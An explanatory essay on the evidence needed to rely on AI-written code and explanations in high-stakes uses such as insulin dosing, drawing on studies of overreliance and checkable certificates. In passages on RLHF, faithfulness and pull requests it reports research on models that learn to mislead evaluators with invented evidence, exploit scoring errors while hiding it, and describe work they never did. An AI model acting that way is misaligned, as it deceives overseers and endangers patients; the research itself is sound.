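# What evidence is needed to accept AI-generated code or explanations in high-stakes decisions

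## The decision to accept, and what counts as evidence

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write working software from a request in plain English. They can also write explanations of how the code works or why an answer to a medical question is correct. In most uses, a mistake wastes an hour or two of somebody's time. But the same tools can write code for a drug pump or a flight computer, where a mistake can injure or kill people. Whoever decides whether to rely on the output needs better evidence than that it looks right.

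An *acceptance decision* is made when someone answerable for the result decides to rely on a piece of code, or an explanation, for a stated use. Being answerable is different from being the author. Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, imagines a developer who skims a model's change and approves it, letting a division by zero into an enrolment program. The model is still the author of the faulty expression, but that does not settle who answers to the student who cannot enrol. The stated use matters because code that is safe in one setting can be dangerous in another. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was dependable on that rocket, but when engineers reused it on Ariane 5, its assumptions about the flight no longer held and the system failed catastrophically. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US expert committee's report on what evidence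 critical software needs, cites the case to show that dependability is a property of a whole system in its surroundings.

### An insulin dose

Suppose a diabetes clinic asks an AI system for a routine that calculates mealtime insulin. The dose has to cover the carbohydrate in the meal and correct a blood glucose level that is off target, so the routine computes

dose = carbohydrate / ratio + (glucose − target) / sensitivity − insulin still active

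and then keeps the result between 0 and a cap of 10 units. The ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and the sensitivity is how far one unit lowers glucose. Take a patient about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate, with a ratio of 10, a glucose reading of 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), a target of 100, a sensitivity of 40, and 1 unit still active from an earlier injection. The meal needs 6 units and the correction 2. Less the active unit, the dose is 7.

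The formula is ordinary. *User Performance Evaluation of Four Blood Glucose Monitoring Systems* used a mealtime formula from a University of California teaching centre, with similar values, to estimate how meter errors affect doses. *AIDCare* (2026) describes a prototype diabetes app whose formula has the same terms as the clinic's routine and a default cap of 15 units.

The routine assumes glucose is in mg/dL, but some meters report it in millimoles per litre (mmol/L), and 1 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL. If the same patient's reading arrives as 10.0 mmol/L, the routine treats it as 10.0 mg/dL. The correction becomes (10 − 100)/40, or −2.25, and the routine returns 2.75 units. That is 4.25 units too few, which by the formula leaves the patient's glucose 170 mg/dL higher than intended. The AI's explanation still reads well, and its arithmetic is correct: the meal calls for 6 units, the correction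 subtracts 2.25 because glucose is below target, and 1 unit is still active, so the dose is 2.75. A nurse would recognise 10 mg/dL as an emergency, but the explanation leaves out the reading.

Real meters have allowed the same confusion. In 2005 Abbott had to correct a line of meters because users could change the units by accident, misread the result and under-treat themselves. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) record of the case, *Class 1 Device Recall ReliOn Ultima Glucose Monitoring System* (2005), puts distribution at about ten million meters since 1999. Fifteen years later another maker recalled a meter for the US market that had left the factory set to mmol/L, this time with no reported injuries, according to the American College of Physicians' *Glucose meter recalled due to incorrect unit of measure* (2020).

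### What makes the decision high-stakes

One factor is how severe the harm could be. Too much insulin can bring on a dangerous low, and too little leaves glucose high. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), who have spent decades on the assurance of aircraft and nuclear software, argue that people should consider how critical the decision is as well as how critical the system is. They ask how much harm a bad decision can do before anyone detects it, and whether anyone can then recover from it.

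Nobody can take back an injected dose, though sugar can offset an excess. A clinic can withdraw a faulty routine in minutes, but that doesn't help the people who have already used it, and their number depends on how much the routine was used before then. A nurse's slip affects one patient, whereas an error in a routine on every patient's phone recurs at every meal where the same conditions arise. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable on such a scale.

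Another consideration is whether errors show before they do harm. Everyone notices a routine that crashes, but a wrong dose of 2.75 units looks like any other dose. After the Abbott recall, a company spokeswoman said that people familiar with their meters would realise if the unit was wrong, but the FDA article that quoted her also mentioned reports of familiar users who had not. This consideration probably matters most in deciding when the evidence is needed. If errors surface early and harmlessly, people can accept code on little evidence and learn the rest from use, but with the insulin routine they need the evidence before the first injection.

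### Meeting the specification, and having the right one

A *specification* is a statement of what the code must do. *Verification* checks whether the code meets its specification, and *validation* checks whether the specification matches what people need. NASA's *IV&amp;V Overview*, a page on the agency's independent software checking, phrases these as two questions, "Are we building the product right?" and "Are we building the right product?"

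The insulin routine can pass verification and still under-dose the patient if its specification calls glucose "a number in mg/dL" but doesn't cover what to do when a meter sends mmol/L. Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues (2015), in *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose*, found the same problem in software that predates AI coding tools. They tested 46 dose calculators and were able to learn the formula behind 21 of them. Of those 21, 18 applied their formula correctly, yet 19 could show a wrong or inappropriate dose even when the user had entered everything correctly. Thirteen of the 46 apps treated a missing glucose reading as zero, which in the clinic's routine would give 2.5 units instead of 7.

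A safeguard helps only if it matches how the error enters the system. *AIDCare*'s calculator locks when glucose is 70 mg/dL or lower, but it applies this limit to a smoothed figure, 35% the latest reading and 65% the running average, so a misread 10.0 can get past it. If the average is 180, one such reading lowers the figure only to about 120, and the calculator still offers a dose unless the fall trips a separate limit on rapid drops.

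According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has been caused by a failure to verify software against its requirements. They trace all the failures to requirements that did not address the hazards, as in the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not handled the failure of a single sensor. Verification still matters, though. Aviation's is slow, expensive and very good, and a clinic using an AI-written routine cannot assume that the routine has been verified to the same standard.

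A second, independent distinction is between explanations and checkable guarantees. An explanation succeeds when it persuades a reader that the code is right, so its success depends partly on the reader. A checkable guarantee pairs a precise claim with a procedure that anyone can run to confirm it, without trusting whoever wrote the code. For example, a machine can check the claim "The dose is never below 0 or above 10 units" for every possible input. But the guarantee covers only that claim, so it still holds if the code returns 2.75 units when the correct dose is 7.

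### Weighing evidence

In its guidance on validating medical software, the FDA concedes that "it is hard to know how much evidence is enough." Probability theory at least gives a way to compare one piece of evidence with another. Take a claim, such as "this routine gives the right dose". The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is the chance of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then says

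odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the odds are the probability that the code is right divided by the probability that it is wrong.

Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that a reviewer is 90% confident that a routine is correct, which is odds of 9 to 1. The AI then gives an explanation of a kind that convinces reviewers for 95% of correct routines and 80% of incorrect ones. A convincing explanation therefore multiplies the odds by 95/80, or about 1.19. This raises them to 10.7 to 1 and the reviewer's confidence to only 91.4%, so the explanation is very weak evidence that the routine is correct.

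Now suppose the reviewer runs a check that 95% of right routines pass and only 1% of wrong ones. The ratio is 95, the odds become 855 to 1, and confidence reaches 99.9%. Right code is equally likely to produce either piece of evidence. The two differ only in how often wrong code produces them, which a reviewer satisfied with a good explanation has no reason to investigate. The result is also sensitive to that rate. If 5% of wrong routines pass the check, the ratio drops to 19 and confidence to 99.4%.

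The idea goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who measured the weight of evidence by the logarithm of this ratio in their wartime codebreaking. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) builds it into a method for safety arguments by requiring evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation, since weak evidence could support either. They mostly advise against putting numbers on this weight and think a judgement of low, medium or high is enough to expose bad evidence. In their worked example, a developer defends a *test oracle*, the means of deciding whether a test's output is correct, with evidence that it worked well on the previous version of the system. This evidence is worthless if the requirements have changed since and nobody knows more about how the oracle works, because the old record is then as likely with an unsound oracle as with a sound one.

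The insulin routine has the same problem. A thousand test cases, all in mg/dL, would catch many faults but not the unit error, because a routine with that error passes every one of them. For that fault, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. A likelihood ratio therefore applies only to a particular claim. In their later paper, Bloomfield and Rushby separate the measured claim ("the routine matched the formula on our tests") from the useful claim that people want to draw from it ("patients will get the right dose"), and they judge the evidence by how well it supports the useful claim.

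How much confidence is enough depends on the stakes, and the range is wide. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that the confidence a critical system needs differs by orders of magnitude from what will do for an everyday one, and that nobody gets there by trying harder with everyday methods. The arithmetic bears them out. Going from 90% to 99.99% confidence cuts the chance of being wrong from one in ten to one in ten thousand, and it takes a likelihood ratio of about 1,100. (Confidence that the code is right is a separate quantity from how often it may fail, for which aviation sets limits as low as one failure in a billion hours.)

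Two checks with a ratio of 95 each would be more than enough, provided that they fail independently. If the wrong routines that pass one check also pass the other, the second adds nothing. It would take about 41 independent explanations of the kind above, and a model's second explanation of its own code is hardly independent of its first. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same method to advanced AI systems and makes the general point that further evidence adds more weight the more surprising or diverse it is, given the evidence before it.

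### Whether it matters that an AI wrote it

This arithmetic is the same whoever wrote the code, but AI authorship affects its inputs, starting with how much anyone checks the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that had ordered its developers to double their output. AI came to write about 90% of proposed code changes, and the volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company kept pace by having work bypass human reviewers. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some reassurance, but people reverse only the errors they notice. Across the 224 organisations in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and the share was typically about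 8 percentage points lower for AI-written changes.

Fluency is another difference between programmers and LLMs. A programmer who has misunderstood the problem will often explain the code badly, so a muddled explanation is a useful warning. An LLM can explain wrong code as fluently as correct code, which raises the denominator of the likelihood ratio (the probability of a fluent explanation when the code is wrong). *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver* (2026) warns of AI-generated systems that are technically plausible but violate the intent or obligations of the people who deploy them.

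A reviewer also cannot question a model the way they would question a colleague. A colleague asked why the routine assumes mg/dL may remember the reason or realize the assumption was a mistake. A model will also give an answer, but *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) points out that its recorded reasoning may be confabulated. The paper adds that reviewers can learn a human author's strengths and weaknesses, whereas an LLM's competence is uneven and partly random.

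A good reply to all this is that code should have to meet the same standard of evidence whoever wrote it, a view that predates AI-generated code. The National Research Council committee wanted developers to be free to use any method as long as they produced the evidence, and it judged the link between a good process and a good product too weak to count as evidence of dependability. The FDA holds device manufacturers responsible for the software in their products even when they bought it from someone else. People wrote the 46 insulin apps that Huckvale and colleagues assessed, and the assessment found faults in all but one.

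The reply is right that an AI-written dose routine should meet the same standard as a human-written one, but the same documents may not be enough to show that it does. A tidy explanation from a colleague who can defend it under questioning may be fairly strong evidence that the code is correct. The same text from a model may be almost no evidence, because a model is much more likely to produce a tidy explanation for wrong code. Code reviewers have long relied on the author's understanding, usually without writing it down. For a model's code, the clinic has to replace that with evidence it can check.

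## How explanations change people's judgement of an answer

The figures used above for a convincing explanation, 95% for correct routines and 80% for incorrect ones, were illustrative. Researchers can measure real ones by showing people a mixture of right and wrong AI answers, some with an explanation and some without, and counting how often people accept each kind. Accepting a wrong AI answer counts as *overreliance*. If an explanation makes people accept right and wrong answers more often by the same amount, they may well feel better informed, but it hasn't helped them tell the two apart.

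### Accepting right and wrong answers alike

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave each of 308 American adults eight hard factual questions, along with answers from a fictitious model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Some answers came alone, some with a paragraph of explanation, some with links to three sources, and some with both. The last column below is calculated from the other two, given that half the answers were right.

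| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The levels of agreement therefore mean little, but the changes are informative. An explanation by itself raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by 4.6. It raised participants' confidence by similar amounts whether the answer was right or wrong. Around two thirds of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question after a bare answer, but only 28% did after an explanation, again whether the answer was right or wrong. This is probably the most worrying result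 for a case like the insulin routine, because the obvious follow-up question, what unit the reading was in, would have exposed the error.

Sources worked better, cutting agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raising agreement with right ones by 6. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People who click on links may be more careful, but a link to a real page at least lets a reader discover that the page conflicts with the answer. The links in this experiment all led to real pages, mostly accurate ones, which is not always true of links from chatbots.

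Participants also agreed less often with wrong answers when the explanation visibly contradicted itself (69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent). Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory. One of them said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. The size of the effect is uncertain because the contradictions were accidental and occurred in only three questions. Even so, 70% is a high rate of agreement when the contradiction is in the same short paragraph, and the explanation of the 2.75-unit insulin dose has no contradiction for a reader to notice.

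How persuasively an explanation is written matters less than one might expect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people to predict from short profiles whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the task and the prompt. One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw the model's explanation, written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

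The researchers had predicted that more persuasion would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reliance rose, but only the neutral explanations produced a clearly significant increase over the prediction alone. Reliance tapered off in the extreme condition, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language off-putting. There was no evidence of any effect on calibration, meaning how closely people's confidence tracked whether they were right.

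People followed the adviser more often but did not become more accurate, even though the adviser was reasonably accurate. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some conditions more. The team did not plan this analysis, so it deserves less trust than the main results, but it agrees with what Kim and colleagues found. It also implies that telling a model to write soberly is no safeguard, because a plain explanation was enough to make people defer to the model.

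### Measuring error verifiability

Counting how often readers accept an answer doesn't isolate the effect of its explanation, because readers would reject some wrong answers even without one. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) separate the explanation's effect from how plausible the answer looks on its own. They define *error verifiability* as how well an explanation lets a reader judge whether an answer is correct, and they measure it in two steps.

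In the first step, a rater sees only the question and the answer, and judges the answer right or wrong. In the second, a rater sees the explanation as well and makes the same judgement. The answer-only judgement sorts the answers into four cells, according to whether the answer really is right and whether the rater accepted it. The judgement with the explanation then gives each cell a score, which is the share of its answers that the rater now judges correctly. *Balanced verifiability* is the average of the four scores:

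v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

The subscripts are the usual names for the cells. A false positive (FP), for example, is a wrong answer that the rater accepted on sight. Suppose a nurse reviews 100 doses from an AI system, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong, with these invented results:

| Dose | Nurse's judgement from the dose alone | Cases | Judged correctly with the explanation | Score |
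|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted (FP) | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Wrong | Rejected (TN) | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Right | Rejected (FN) | 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| Right | Accepted (TP) | 80 | 76 | 0.95 |

Balanced verifiability is (0.20 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.95)/4, or 0.64. Weighting the four cells equally prevents readers from scoring well just because the model is usually correct. A nurse who accepted every dose would be right 90 times out of 100 but would score only 0.5, with 0 in both wrong-dose cells and 1 in both right-dose cells. A nurse who ignored the explanations and kept her first judgements would also score 0.5.

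With the explanations, the nurse caught only four of the ten wrong doses, down from five without them. She still judged more doses correctly overall, 88 instead of 85, but only because she doubted fewer of the right ones. An average that suggests improvement, like the 0.64 here, can therefore go with worse error-catching. Where mistakes are dangerous, it is safer to look at the two wrong-answer scores by themselves.

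Zhu and colleagues asked 19 undergraduates who had passed an entrance test to judge a model's answers to 40 competition-style mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers with explanations and eight without, and had up to four minutes for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The students were right 83.6% of the time from the answer alone and 80.9% with the explanation, or about 127 and 123 correct judgements out of 152. A difference of four judgements is far too small to show that explanations do harm, but the results make a large benefit unlikely, at least for readers who can work the problem out for themselves.

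Three small AI models judged the same answers. Explanations raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%, but the models reached 85.0% without explanations when they could reason before answering. The explanations had apparently replaced reasoning that the models could do themselves.

All the other results in *Justified or Just Convincing?* come from these AI raters, because collecting human judgements on that scale was impractical. The raters' agreement with the students was moderate, at about 0.5 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The team let the AI raters reason before judging an answer alone, but not before judging an answer with an explanation, to match the students as closely as possible. Because of this difference, the scores are better for comparing different models' explanations than for showing the effect of adding an explanation.

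### Training on human approval

Developers train chatbots partly by having people rate or compare answers, then shifting the model towards the kind they prefer. Because people approve of answers that look right to them, this training can make a model's answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show a model learning to mislead people through ordinary training, in this case reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), without anyone deliberately teaching it to. A small model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and human evaluators had three minutes to judge each one. The training barely changed how often the model was right, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In a second version, which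 learned from the preferences of ordinary chatbot users, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For computer programs, which evaluators had ten minutes each to judge, it rose by 18 percentage points. According to the evaluators' feedback, the trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence and built consistent arguments for false conclusions.

These models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even then, and the evaluators worked under time pressure. Later findings are less uniform. Zhu and colleagues followed two open models of similar size, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through successive stages of training. Their clearest example is Tulu on primary-school word problems. Before preference training, the model's explanations enabled raters to catch 71.7% of the wrong answers they had accepted on sight. After preference training, raters caught 60.2%, while the model's accuracy had risen from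 66% to 82%.

Across both models and four sets of questions, that score fell in six of eight comparisons. The score for wrong answers that raters had initially rejected fell in all eight, by two to six points, so raters more often abandoned a correct suspicion after reading the later explanations. The balanced average still rose in six of the eight because raters became better at confirming right answers. This is the same pattern as in the nurse's case, and the average alone does not show it.

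Some of the decline may simply reflect which problems the model still gets wrong. As a model improves, it stops making mistakes on easy problems, so its remaining wrong answers are on harder ones, where any error is more difficult to spot. This may also partly explain why, in Zhu and colleagues' comparison of seven finished models, the more accurate ones often scored lower. On the word problems, OLMo 2 was right 75% of the time and scored 0.76, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 was right 96% of the time and scored 0.57. Of the wrong answers that raters had accepted on sight, they later caught 47% of OLMo's but only 7% of DeepSeek's.

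But DeepSeek's figure rests on only about eight mistakes, because it got 96% of the 200 questions right. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception, with 90% accuracy on the competition mathematics and the highest verifiability of the seven models, 0.83. All seven are well behind the best models of late 2026. The evidence indicates that verifiability does not automatically improve with accuracy, but it is too limited to show that better models generally write more misleading explanations.

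Even so, the result matters for anyone who plans to use a more capable model and have a person read its explanations. The better model will make fewer mistakes, but the person may catch a smaller share of them.

### Doctors and AI advice

Most of the people in these experiments were answering questions outside their expertise. Professional experience helps people resist bad advice, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions came without explanations, and the researchers had first built up trust by giving the radiologists ten correct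 suggestions.

Explanations have not reliably stopped people from accepting wrong AI answers. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, summarises two studies. Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when visual explanations were included. Umerenkov and colleagues found that physicians were more likely to agree with a diagnosis when a language model explained it, though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

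In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions unaided and then with a language model's help, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Supporting citations made physicians more likely to accept the model's advice, even when it was wrong. Physicians who had first answered incorrectly accepted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a citation, compared with 34% when it did not. Physicians who had first answered correctly kept their answer against incorrect advice only 35% of the time when the advice came with a citation, compared with 92% when it did not.

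This seems to contradict the finding that sources reduce overreliance. One possible reason is that the studies used different sources. Theta's links mostly led to accurate pages, so a reader who followed one from a wrong answer would probably find information that contradicted it. A citation that appears to support wrong advice doesn't alert the reader to the error, and a busy doctor may take its presence as a sign that someone has already checked the advice, when it shows only that the reader could check something. The questions with citations may also have differed from those without.

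### When checking becomes cheaper

Some explanations help people catch errors. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The paper's clearest example is an AI system that reports that there is a way through a maze. Someone who doubts the answer must search the maze from scratch, but if the system also draws the route, they can check whether it crosses a wall. Drawing most of the route would probably be enough, since it would still save most of the work.

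How much an explanation helps a reader check an answer depends on the question. If the question is whether a maze has a route to an exit, a drawn route that hits no walls confirms that it does. A route that hits a wall shows that the explanation is bad, but another route may exist. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, drawing the path to the recommended exit would be of little use, because the reader has nothing to compare it with. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would do better if they saw the shortest path to each exit.

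Fok and Weld distinguish explanations that help a person verify an answer from the kind that researchers had studied most, which shows the features that influenced a prediction. If a system highlights the sentence "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm where Einstein was born. But if it highlights the cheerful sentences in a film review, the reader still can't tell from them whether the review is favourable, because a damning verdict may be in a sentence that the system left unmarked. Both explanations may accurately report what influenced the system, but Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, this accuracy matters less than whether a person can verify the answer.

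To support the theory, Fok and Weld reviewed 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies, looking for cases where a person and an AI system together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five tasks where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the pair also did better when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already known.

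The theory also makes sense of the experiment with persuasive explanations. A student's study hours and absences don't determine whether the student passes, so participants couldn't use any explanation based on them to verify the prediction, only to judge how plausible it was.

People behaved much better in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a fact-checking experiment in which 208 people assessed eight claims with the help of an AI system. The system gave a verdict, a percentage for its certainty and, in two of the three groups, a written explanation. One kind of explanation quoted or summarised the evidence for the verdict, and the other pointed out where the evidence agreed or conflicted. Everyone could click to open the two underlying documents on the same screen. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

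When the AI's verdict was wrong, participants whose explanation justified the verdict chose to use it 39.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for those whose explanation dealt with uncertainty and 35.5% for those given no explanation. These differences were not statistically significant, so explanations did not measurably increase overreliance here. Several participants said they spotted errors in the AI's logic by comparing its explanation with the documents.

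This is good evidence that explanations need not mislead, though it has limits. The study could reliably detect only effects of at least medium size, so it does not rule out a small increase from explanations that justify the verdict. Every group had the documents, so we can't tell how much of the good result was due to them. Explanations also replaced some checking. Of the people without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had one. Still, nearly everyone opened at least one document, whereas most of Kim's participants never followed a link. Having the evidence on the same screen may explain the difference, as may the instructions to decide whether the AI's verdict was good enough to release.

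Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by rewriting explanations without changing the answers. Numbering the steps, simplifying the language or making the tone more professional produced no consistent improvement, and on the word problems every change lowered verifiability. Expressing doubt where the model was least confident barely helped, because models often cannot detect their own errors.

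Two methods did work, and both added information that the original explanation lacked. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with several alternative attempts at the same problem and wrote any disagreements into the explanation. This raised balanced verifiability by 0.02 to 0.08, mostly by helping raters spot wrong answers, but it did not work reliably on factual questions. For those, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones in the text, which raised balanced verifiability by 0.03 to 0.09. The gains from both methods are modest, and the second requires a fact-checker that one already trusts.

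*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the wider literature and distinguishes between suspecting an answer, checking it, and relying on it. Someone may suspect an answer and still use it, or check it and miss the error. General warnings that AI can make mistakes are the easiest measure for an organisation to adopt, but have weak and mixed effects. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looks more promising, probably because they then know what to check.

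The insulin routine's explanation leaves out the meter reading, so the nurse could recheck every sum in it and still approve 2.75 units. If it began with the line "Meter reading 10.0, taken as mg/dL", she could compare that unit with the one on the meter's display in a couple of seconds. If the display showed mmol/L, she would know that the dose was wrong.

That line would deserve weight because it reveals a fact that would be different if the dose were right, and the nurse has the knowledge and means to check it. In terms of the likelihood ratio, a wrong dose would now be much less likely to pass her review. But this holds only if she looks at the meter, and only for unit errors. If the routine had the wrong sensitivity for the patient, the unit would match and the dose would still be wrong.

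## Explanations that can be checked

An explanation usually mixes several kinds of statement in the same confident tone, and each kind needs a different check. "The patient's glucose is 10 mg/dL" is about the world, and the nurse can compare it with the meter. "The routine never returns more than 10 units" is about the code, so somebody has to run or analyse the routine. "I assumed mg/dL because the clinic is American" is about how the model reached its answer, and checking it takes an experiment on the model because neither the meter nor the code can confirm it.

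Statements about the world are the most familiar kind of explanation that can be checked. A reader can check them by looking up the source, going back to the data or redoing the calculation. The check has to use something other than the model, because a model that has misread a meter will usually repeat the mistake when asked to confirm the reading.

### Descriptions of code

A coding agent is an AI system that edits a project's files by itself. When it finishes, it normally submits a pull request, which is a proposed change with a written description. Reviewers rely on the description to learn what the change is for and how much it affects, so a false description can lead them to check the wrong things.

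*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) compares agents' descriptions of their code changes with the actual changes, across about 23,000 pull requests from five agents. About 1.7% were seriously inconsistent, and the most common fault was describing work that the agent had not done. Developers accepted 28% of the inconsistent pull requests, compared with 80% of the others. The acceptance rate may have been lower because developers noticed the mismatches, or because the changes were also poor in other ways.

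A rate of 1.7% is low, but an accurate description is not evidence that the code is right. The clinic's routine, for example, is faulty even though "Calculates the dose from carbohydrate and glucose in mg/dL" describes it accurately.

The best way to check a description of code is to run the code. Suppose the agent reports that the routine now accepts readings in either unit. The nurse can test this without reading any code by entering the same patient twice, once with 180 mg/dL and once with 10.0 mmol/L. Both doses should be 7 units. If the second is 2.75, the description is false. Matching doses would be weaker evidence that it is true, since the routine might still fail on other readings.

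### The model's reasons for its own answer

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what produced the model's answer. Researchers test this by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. They can't rely on asking the model, because its reply would be another explanation that needs testing.

Say a model recommends 5 units instead of 7 "because the patient plans to exercise". To test this explanation, an experimenter can delete the note about exercise and ask again several times, since a model's answers vary between runs. If the model still recommends 5, exercise was probably not the reason. But it might have been one of two reasons that were each sufficient alone, in which case deleting only one would change nothing. The experimenter therefore has to remove the other possible reasons as well before calling the explanation unfaithful.

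The reverse experiment is easier to interpret. Researchers add something to the prompt that should not affect the answer, select the cases where it does, and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Their explanations gave other reasons for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

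In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length before answering. They added a hint to each question and counted only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, models learned during training to exploit errors in an automatic scoring system. They exploited the errors on nearly every question, but in five of the six test environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

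Based on these figures, if a model that used a hint fails to mention it 75% of the time, and a model that didn't use it never mentions it, then the lack of a mention has a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.3 (1/0.75) in favour of the hint having played no part. This is very weak evidence, so a clinic can't conclude that a model ignored a patient's insurance status just because the explanation doesn't mention it.

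The results of such experiments may not carry over to harder tasks. A hint that gives the answer away takes no thought to use, so the model doesn't need to write about it. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out intermediate steps, a monitor reading those steps can usually detect what the model is doing. Written reasoning is then fairly good evidence about the hard parts of a problem, but poor evidence that no simple bias affected the result.

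All these models are well behind those of late 2026. Newer ones may have better self-knowledge, but that does not necessarily help the reader. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding by Mayne and colleagues (2026) that leading models have privileged knowledge of themselves, but that this does not lead to explanations people can verify.

Faithfulness matters less when the reader can verify the answer itself, as Fok and Weld argue. It matters a great deal to a reader who can't check the answer and relies on the stated reasons, and to anyone who wants to predict how the model will treat the next patient.

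### Certificates

A *certificate* is extra output that lets someone confirm a result with a simple, trusted procedure, without having to trust whoever produced it. Suppose a model is asked whether 8,051 is prime and answers that it isn't, because 8,051 = 83 × 97. Someone without the factors could divide by each prime in turn and would succeed at the twenty-third, 83, but checking the model's factors takes only one multiplication. The check works whether the model reasoned well, guessed or copied the factors.

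The multiplication confirms exactly one claim, that these two numbers multiply to 8,051. If the model had added that 83 and 97 are themselves prime, the reader would need to check that separately. (It is quick here: neither number divides by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and any larger factor would have to come paired with a smaller one.)

A claim that something is the best possible needs more than the answer, as with the nearest exit from the maze. Take a clinic C, a hospital H and two junctions, A and B, joined by these roads:

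| Road | Length | Difference between the labels at its ends |
|---|---|---|
| C to A | 4 km | 4 |
| C to B | 3 km | 3 |
| A to B | 2 km | 1 |
| A to H | 5 km | 5 |
| B to H | 7 km | 6 |

A model gives a 9 km route through A as the shortest way from C to H. Adding the two legs, 4 km and 5 km, confirms the length but doesn't rule out a shorter route, and on a map of a whole country nobody could check every route.

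The model can do better by also giving each place a number (0 for C, 3 for B, 4 for A and 9 for H). The reader then checks that the numbers at the two ends of each road differ by no more than the road's length in kilometres, as the last column of the table shows. Any route from C to H must raise the number from 0 to 9, and no road raises it by more than one per kilometre, so every route is at least 9 km long. Five subtractions are enough to rule out any shorter route, including those nobody thought of. The guarantee applies only to the map, and it fails if the map omits a road.

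Many questions have certificates of this sort that are easy to check. A solution to an equation can be substituted back in, and a hospital rota can be compared with the rules it must satisfy. A single counterexample refutes a general claim, so it is much easier to show that code is wrong than that it is right. The reading of 10.0 mmol/L and the resulting dose of 2.75 units are enough to prove that the insulin routine has a fault, but no single reading can prove that it has none.

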